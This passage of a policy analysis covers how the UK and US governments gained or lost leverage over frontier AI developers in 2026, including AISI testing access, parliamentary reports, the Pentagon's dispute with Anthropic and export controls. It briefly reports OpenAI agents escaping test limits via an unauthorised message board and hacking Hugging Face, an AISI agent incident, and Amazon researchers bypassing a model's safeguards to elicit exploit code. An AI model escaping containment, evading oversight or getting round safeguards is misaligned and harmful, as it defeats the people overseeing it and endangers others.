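The Cabinet Office declined to criticise Anthropic. Its spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release. So American developers had not adopted a common policy of refusing AISI access. But a government that wants access to Anthropic's future models has an obvious reason not to embarrass the company for withholding one. That would have made it awkward to use the science committee's idea of naming developers that refuse, and the newspaper had already named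 Anthropic anyway.

American testers also weaken AISI's bargaining position. The hypothetical developer in the first section agreed to a $20 million test because the findings were worth $8 million to it, which brought the net cost to $12 million, less than the $15 million it expected to lose by refusing. If an American organisation could find most of the same flaws, AISI's work would add only $2 million, the net cost would rise to $18 million, and the developer would refuse. AISI therefore has to find flaws that other testers miss if it wants developers to keep agreeing to its tests.

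TNW suggested that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. Mythos 5.2 followed in November, but there is no clear public confirmation that AISI tested it before release or that Anthropic withheld it from the institute. On 17 November Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI's way of working had been under threat because it relied on developers' goodwill. They urged the institute to prove its value beyond its relationships with developers.

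### Ministers defend voluntary cooperation

The government faced pressure over safety incidents as well as access. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) to Narayan. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

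Onwurah also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. His appointment suggests that developers also have informal ways to influence government.

Three days later, in a statement to Parliament titled *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister argued that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents. All of them had happened in testing or development, some after developers had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Narayan promised £115 million for AI biosecurity and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government would also consider whether its cyber security rules and guidance needed strengthening for autonomous systems. The statement did not propose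 a frontier AI bill.

This is a reasonable argument against requiring developers to submit models before launch, since that would not have stopped agents from escaping during development. But if ordinary precautions would have prevented the incidents, the developers had failed to take them voluntarily, which is an argument for making those precautions compulsory.

AISI had an incident of its own that summer, in a test that deliberately gave an agent internet access. It stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, and it is now tightening its controls. The incident may still make developers more cautious about giving AISI access to their most capable models, whether or not the law requires it.

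Voluntary cooperation can also give testers more than a statute would. A law might entitle AISI to the finished product for a fixed number of days, but AISI's most useful work probably depends on engineers who are willing to explain how a safeguard works or switch it off for an experiment. A company that shares a model only because the law requires it may not offer this help, much as the nursing home managers Braithwaite studied did the minimum for inspectors they resented. But a company that cooperates voluntarily can stop at its next launch.

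### The Commons committee asks for powers

In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes MPs and peers, called for an AI safety law and a new oversight body with real powers, covering the whole AI supply chain. Woollacott (2026) reported the proposal in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a session on the subject held by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October. The committee first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. It also asked the companies how they worked with AISI, whose staff appeared last. AISI probably could not have arranged such a confrontation without damaging its relations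 with the companies.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises AISI but finds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will provide access to new models, disclose incidents, or act when their own assessment of a model's safety differs from the government's. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as opposition politics.

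The report identifies ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models and the lack of a power to restrict or halt their deployment. Anthropic's releases in 2026 show why Britain might need both. A power to obtain models would have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. It would not have helped with the earlier complaint about Mythos and Fable, because AISI had already tested those models and could do nothing about their release. With only a power to stop releases, ministers would have to rely largely on the developer's own account of the danger.

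A threat to restrict a popular model would be more plausible than a threat to ban it completely, which would be as hard to believe as the television regulator's threat to take a station off the air. Ministers could limit the model to approved customers until the developer fixed a particular flaw. Anthropic already limits Mythos in this way by choice. This would give Britain one of the middle levels of the enforcement pyramid that it lacks.

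The committee also found too few controls on how developers train models and use them internally before offering them for sale, and no requirement for evidence of safety before release. It wants mandatory incident reports, stronger protection for whistleblowers and tighter safeguards for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them. It suggests that Britain may also need a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower rules and an international convention.

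A select committee can recommend a law but cannot introduce one for the government. Ministers normally reply to such reports within two months, in this case by mid-January 2027.

### AISI's letter and Burnham's reply

AISI's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November, eleven days after the committee reported. They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they described themselves as "highly uncertain". They also told the prime minister that no known method ensures that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

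Burnham replied in public the next day, before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Commons committees. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, published a transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The prime minister read out parts of the letter and set out four principles:

- People must be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents rapidly.
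- Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage risks.
- AI should serve good purposes, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Liam Byrne asked whether the companies would accept this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that people at the leading developers, including Anthropic, were worried about the pace of development and that some had called for governments to intervene.

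In its announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. It promises a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and says AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain will then use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. The recent Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence.

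The only bill the announcement names is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers organisations that might be attacked. It would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to protect themselves better and to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The announcement does not suggest that the bill would give AISI a right to test models or let ministers stop a release.

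The letter gave AISI's judgement unusual prominence, but it probably did not cause the prime minister's intervention. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He had also spoken to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the Saturday, the day before the letter was dated. AISI more likely influenced ministers through months of private advice.

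Calls for a law continued. On 4 December, PoliticsHome's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026) reported that the technology committee's chair wanted urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption.

### Whether a British law could bind American companies

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the leading models come from companies headquartered in the US and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". This is too pessimistic if it means that Parliament can do nothing about these companies, because Parliament can set conditions for selling a product in Britain wherever the seller is based. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there.

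The Online Safety Act already works this way. It applies to foreign websites with a significant number of British users, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or ask a court to block its service. Enforcement is harder against a company with nothing to lose in Britain. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in 2025, but the site, which had already sued the regulator in an American court, refused to pay. Frontier developers have far more to lose, including British staff, business customers and government contracts.

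A law that barred developers from selling a model in Britain until AISI had tested it would still give AISI less than it wants, because Parliament could not easily stop a launch in California. Suppose delaying a worldwide launch for a month of testing would cost a developer $20 million, and Britain accounts for 5 percent of sales. The developer could launch on schedule everywhere else and delay only the British release, at a cost of about $1 million. AISI would get its test, but after millions of people elsewhere had started using the model. By then, some flaws would be public, and the developer would have less reason to make expensive changes.

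British businesses would also fall a month behind foreign competitors and complain to the ministers responsible. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Defenders may need the newest models to find weaknesses before attackers do, so the government would be reluctant to keep those models out of the country for long.

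The danger described in AISI's letter is harder for Britain to regulate, because a developer that uses an unreleased model in San Francisco to build the next one is not selling anything in Britain. A British law could cover similar work at Google DeepMind's London laboratories, but strict rules might encourage Google to move that work to California. An international agreement would avoid this problem if the US joined it, which helps explain Burnham's interest in the G20.

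The US government could also oppose a British law directly. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, temporarily cutting off foreign users. If similar controls applied to an unreleased model, a British law requiring an American company to hand the model to AISI could force the company to break American law. The company would almost certainly obey the US government, which can do it far more harm than Britain can.

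A threat to legislate is therefore most credible if Britain asks for something modest. Developers would find it much easier to obey a duty to let AISI test a model before its British launch than to leave the British market. They might then prefer to give AISI earlier access voluntarily, so that they could launch everywhere on the same day. But ministers would have to convince the companies that a bill was coming, after more than two years without one.

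## Government contracts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Ministers who cannot get an AI safety law through a legislature can still decide which models their departments buy and on what terms. The US government used this lever against Anthropic in 2026, with far more force than AISI or CAISI could apply, but its aim was to get the company to drop two of its safety restrictions.

### What a government can demand as a customer

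Suppose a health ministry wants a model that summarises patients' records. It can limit bids to developers that have passed a security review. The contract can require the developer, for example, to report serious failures within three days, and can allow the ministry to inspect the developer's test results. If the developer breaks the terms, the ministry can withhold payment or end the contract. For serious misconduct, many governments can also exclude a company from future contracts, which American officials call debarment.

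These measures amount to a small enforcement pyramid, and they can be very credible. A threatened law may never pass, but an official who finds a compulsory test report missing from a bid will normally reject the bid, so p in the first section's inequality is close to 1. L may be small, however, because a developer that refuses loses only the profit on that government's business. A government that badly needs the model may also waive its own condition.

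Frontier developers already accept intrusive checks to win government contracts. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, the Pentagon's security agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also test each new version of Claude before approving it for operational use.

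### Hiring rules for federal contractors

Some of the best evidence that contract conditions can change firms comes from hiring. An executive order required federal contractors to practise affirmative action from 1965 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A firm with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more had to compare its workforce with the available labour pool and set goals for employing underrepresented groups. The Labor Department could audit the firm and, in the worst cases, seek to bar it from government work.

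In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), the economist Conrad Miller used annual reports in which larger employers record the race of their staff and whether they are federal contractors. He compared changes at workplaces that first came under the affirmative action rule for contractors with changes at workplaces whose status stayed the same. Five years after it first applied to a workplace, the rule had raised Black employees' share of the workforce by an average of 0.8 percentage points, or eight people at a plant with 1,000 workers.

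The share kept growing at a similar pace after a workplace stopped being subject to the rule. Miller attributes this partly to better methods of screening applicants, which employers had developed to meet the requirement and had no reason to abandon. A developer that hired a testing team to win a contract might likewise keep the team afterwards. But unlike better screening, which helps an employer with every hire, a safety test costs the developer money whenever it delays a launch.

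The government also had an easier task with these contractors than it would have with AI companies. It had a staff of auditors to check their records, and it could replace most of them with a competitor, whereas very few companies make frontier models.

### American rules for buying AI

Three memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set general terms for how federal agencies use and buy AI. The Pentagon has added its own rule, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, has proposed another.

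| Rule | Main requirements | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-21, April 2025 | Agencies test and monitor AI that strongly affects people's rights or safety | Safety and civil rights |
| OMB memorandum M-25-22, April 2025 | Agencies avoid dependence on one supplier, protect government data and favour American products | Competition and data protection |
| OMB memorandum M-26-04, December 2025 | Language models are truthful and ideologically neutral, and vendors supply documentation | Political neutrality |
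| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | AI contracts permit "any lawful use" | Unrestricted military use |
| GSA draft clause, March 2026 | Vendors license AI for any lawful government purpose | Unrestricted government use, neutrality and data protection |

Only the first rule is mainly about safety, and it concerns harm an agency might do with AI. An agency that uses a model to help decide who receives disability benefits must first test it for that job and keep people overseeing it. The agency does not have to check whether the same model could help a terrorist design a pathogen. The memorandum also exempts national security systems.

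Memorandum M-26-04 carries out an order that Trump signed in July 2025 against what he called "woke AI". Vendors must give agencies their acceptable use policies and documents such as model cards, which Google was late to publish in 2025. The US government already makes some purchases conditional on documents that matter for safety, although it collects them to judge neutrality. A later administration would need only a new memorandum to demand safety test results in the same way.

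GSA published its draft a week after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The draft would have barred a vendor's AI from refusing government requests based on the vendor's own discretionary policies. Restrictions like the two Anthropic was defending would have conflicted with that clause.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic allowed them more uses than ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human control.

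That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, intelligence officers might combine records that are each legal to obtain into a detailed account of someone's life. Amodei also considered Claude too unreliable to control weapons without human supervision.

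The Pentagon objected to a private company limiting military operations that the law allowed. Its officials also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use. Under Secretary Emil Michael still wrote that the episode raised concerns that the software might stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later appeals court ruling.

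Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (titled Secretary of War under the Trump administration) met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and stop other agencies and the Pentagon's partners from working with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

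Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic said the government had historically reserved the label for US adversaries and had never publicly applied it to an American company.

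Agencies acted quickly. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform the same day, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use Claude on 28 February. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed within days. Offices in the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, also removed Anthropic's products. CAISI's testing agreement with Anthropic gave CAISI no say in these decisions.

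### OpenAI takes a contract

Hours after Trump's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The contract allowed the models to be used for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, partly by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. The company would also run the models on cloud servers, keep its own safeguards in place and involve staff with security clearances. In an internal memo, Amodei called the promised safeguards "safety theater".

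After criticism from customers and some of its own staff, OpenAI amended the contract in early March. The new wording prohibited the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon seems to have accepted from OpenAI at least part of what it had refused Anthropic. The two companies' terms still differed, because Anthropic wanted prohibitions that applied regardless of what the law allowed.

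Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei a revised draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

### The courts disagree

Anthropic sued over each designation in a different court, as the two laws required. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The designation in her case was made under a 2010 law on the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. The government had justified it only with a four-page memorandum by Michael, and had since conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models.

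Lin also struck down the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, which had no basis in the statute. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked. Anthropic's lawyer had made a similar point to the appeals court in Washington in May, saying the government could simply not buy Claude if the product did not meet its needs. Bloomberg Law covered the hearing in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

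The appeals court was less sympathetic to Anthropic. In April it declined to suspend the second designation while the case continued, and MeriTalk quoted its view that Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm". On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The designation rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk, which the majority read as covering anyone who could manipulate a product to deny its function. In the majority's view, Anthropic could do this because it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the company's good intentions did not matter.

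The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion, because it appears in the law alongside words such as "sabotage". She also warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

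Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company warned of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to it, having reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

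For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott. If the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law stands, a department could probably use the law for safety reasons as well. A model that nobody outside the developer has tested for hidden behaviour seems at least as clear a supply chain risk as one whose maker states its restrictions openly.

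Lin's ruling also limits other informal levers. She relied on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to cut ties with a gun-rights group. The Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone for their speech. An American AI body that urged cloud providers or insurers to drop a developer would have to show that it was responding to a danger rather than to the developer's opinions.

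### What happened to Anthropic's customers

Many consumers sided with Anthropic. The market researcher Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on 28 February from the day before, after OpenAI announced its contract. Claude's US downloads rose 51 percent the same day, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

Those figures cover a single day, and a large percentage increase in uninstalls can still involve a small share of users. OpenAI had more than a billion weekly users by August, according to the investment research firm Sacra (Sacra's *Anthropic*). Consumers also matter less to Anthropic than to OpenAI. In the year to September, customers who each spent at least $100,000 accounted for 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

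More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about the government's measures, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* lists other deals that executives described. One customer paused a $15 million deal, and another cut $5 million from a $10 million contract. Two financial firms would not complete deals worth a combined $80 million unless they could cancel at will.

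Anthropic's total revenue nevertheless grew rapidly, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. The fastest growth came just after the designation, although Lin's injunction was by then protecting the company from most of the government's measures. In the third quarter, growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic's price cuts and its purchases of expensive short-term computing capacity explain this better than the Pentagon dispute does. The company estimates that the price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

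Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute. It told the courts it had lost billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check that figure, and a plaintiff has a reason to make its losses look large. Even a $3 billion loss would equal only 9 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

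### The contract and the wider exclusion

The contract was far smaller than those sums. Its ceiling was $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, which is 2.2 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, the company's annualized revenue was about $68 billion, which brought that share down to 0.15 percent. The actual shares may be smaller, because the Pentagon did not have to spend the full amount.

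Other government business depended on the same decision. After the designation, executives cut their forecast for annual public-sector revenue in 2026 from more than $500 million to about $350 million. The $150 million reduction is one and a half times the annual value of the Pentagon contract. Executives also described private deals worth another $100 million, although some of those customers wanted different terms and had not left.

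A supplier may also have to remove the product from work it does for the government. Suppose an engineering firm uses Claude to write software for both a navy radar and a commercial airline. If the rules forbid Claude on the radar project, the firm can maintain two systems or switch both projects to a competing model. Switching may be simpler, and Anthropic would then lose the airline work too. Anthropic feared losing 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers if the measures took full effect.

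Hegseth originally threatened much greater damage when he announced that military contractors would have to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military and sell Claude through their cloud services. Google also supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, under a hosting commitment of at least $121 billion. If these companies had had to stop doing business with Anthropic, it would have lost major sales channels and much of its ability to run its models. A dispute over a contract worth $100 million a year could therefore have put most of Anthropic's business at risk.

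The formal designation turned out to be much narrower than the threat, which was most alarming in the few days before anyone had read the legal documents. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers on 5 March that the designation covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Inc.'s *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026) reported that Microsoft and Google both said they could keep offering Claude for non-defence work.

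### Why the threat failed

Anthropic refused even though Hegseth had given it a deadline and specified the penalty. Either it thought that accepting the Pentagon's terms would harm it more than the penalty would, or it expected the courts to reduce the penalty. According to Lin's ruling, Anthropic's position was that abandoning the limits would erode the company's founding purpose. Some of its researchers might also have left if it had done so.

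The government's need for the technology also weakened its position. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its designation in court, Anthropic briefed officials on its new Mythos model. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA started using it that month. The government was treating Anthropic as a danger while seeking its newest product, which made it harder to argue that the government could do without the company.

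But Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and the Pentagon soon had OpenAI's models for its classified work. Using its contracts as leverage therefore got the military most of what it wanted, though from a different company. A buyer concerned about safety could not use substitutes in quite the same way, because if a ministry rejects an untested model and buys a tested one, its own staff are safer but the untested model remains on sale to everyone else.

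The dispute also shows that buyers can use this lever for whatever they want. The power to exclude a developer could support a demand for more testing or for fewer safeguards, and in 2026 the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. This creates a risk for safety bodies. If developers come to associate government customers with demands to remove safeguards, the more cautious ones may become reluctant to depend on government business, and safety conditions attached to that business would then influence them less.

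### Buying only tested models

No national government appears to require AI developers to submit models for testing before public release, or to publish a safety framework, as a general condition of government contracts. The Pentagon's own tests of Claude come closest, but they take place before military use, which may be after the public launch. California took a step in this direction in March 2026, when Governor Newsom told state officials to recommend certifications in which AI vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Those subjects do not include catastrophic risks.

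In Europe, public buyers can use voluntary model contract clauses based on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The clauses mainly concern particular uses, such as software that sorts job applicants. Britain's non-binding agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI cover public services and cooperation with AISI, but they do not make purchases depend on AISI's tests.

Such a condition would be strong enough only if enough departments adopted it. The hypothetical developer in the first section would pay $20 million for a pre-release test. If it refused, it would lose the profit from the contract, not the full contract value. At 15 percent, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter, a contract worth $100 million a year yields $15 million in profit, so the developer would give up the contract. If every agency imposed the same condition and the developer expected $500 million a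 year in public-sector revenue, it would risk losing $75 million and would agree to the test. It would still agree, narrowly, with three major launches a year, because the tests would cost $60 million.

A fast-growing developer can more easily give up a government contract. Anthropic took in about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If a launch delay cost it 2 percent of one month's revenue, it would lose more than a full year of the Pentagon contract was worth. Making government purchases conditional on testing will therefore probably work better if the testing does not delay the launch, which requires AISI or CAISI to have enough staff to finish on time.

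Neither AISI nor CAISI can impose the condition. A minister or a budget office would have to write it, and contracting officers in dozens of departments would have to refuse models that their colleagues wanted to use. The two bodies could supply the test and certify that a developer had taken part, which would give them some influence over purchases. But a president or minister who preferred an untested model could drop the condition as easily as Trump ended the hiring rule for contractors.

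## The June 2026 executive order and the export controls on Anthropic

In June 2026, President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for the government to test AI models before release. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two newest models. Export controls can restrict a developer's business with other customers, whereas a government that stops buying from a developer withdraws only its own business. The testing scheme had no penalties of its own, but developers had now seen another part of the government use export law against one of them.

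### The terms of the order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after Mythos's hacking ability alarmed officials. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cyber defence agency.

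Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The period ends when the first outside partners receive the model, not at public release as news reports often say. If a developer plans to release a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access would begin around 1 September.

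Because the tests measure only hacking, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would not be covered.

The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in the section setting up the scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later section preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. Trump created no licensing power, but he kept any existing power that could have the same effect.

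### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the public, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence before it could let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model in the US or abroad. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

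Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Most export controls instead apply to every company that sells a listed product. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often sent such letters to chip companies about customers in China, but never one this broad.

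The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The letter applied equally to Canadians and Britons, even though this rule concerns particular countries.

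It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. A customer sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, but never receives the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power.

The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. An American company may give a foreign national in the US a program in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer could, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. The article argues that if this possibility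 does not make the program a controlled export, the possibility of distillation should not make a model one. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and considered its legal authority plausible, though he found the facts unclear.

Lutnick did not say in the letter what had prompted it. The main concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration maintained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that officials worried about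 a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

Anthropic disputed the danger, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But if it is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could have used the other models.

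### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick relaxed the controls in a second letter on 26 June, letting Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He lifted them on 30 June. The table shows who could use each model, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which launched under separate restrictions.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected partners | Public | Not yet launched |
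| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet launched |
| 26 June | Approved US organisations | Nobody | About 20 approved companies |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others | Public | Approved companies |
| 9 July | As above | Public | Public |

Sources disagree on some details. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) dates Fable 5's return to 30 June, but according to Anthropic's timeline, the controls ended that day and users regained access on 1 July. Semafor counted more than 100 institutions on the list for Mythos 5, including major companies and government agencies, while *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the recipients as a small group of American cybersecurity firms.

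Anthropic made concessions to get this result. It trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejects more harmless coding requests than before. Sobhan reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on procedures for its future models.

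Anthropic went further in its own list of commitments, promising government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their tests. AISI and CAISI usually have to ask for such help as a favour. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises, whereas no agency could have punished a company for ignoring the White House commitments of 2023. The new commitments might help explain why Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American testers in September but not to AISI.

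### OpenAI's restricted launch

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, but only to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had limited the launch at the government's request, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The request followed concerns from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments could use the model.

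On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had received a green light for a full launch, which followed two days later. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases belonged to the companies. The official was legally correct, since no statute or order required OpenAI to wait.

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during those two weeks, while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. CAISI also tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both "extraordinarily strong". The administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so the public learned of this opinion from Anthropic, whose safeguards CAISI had tested.

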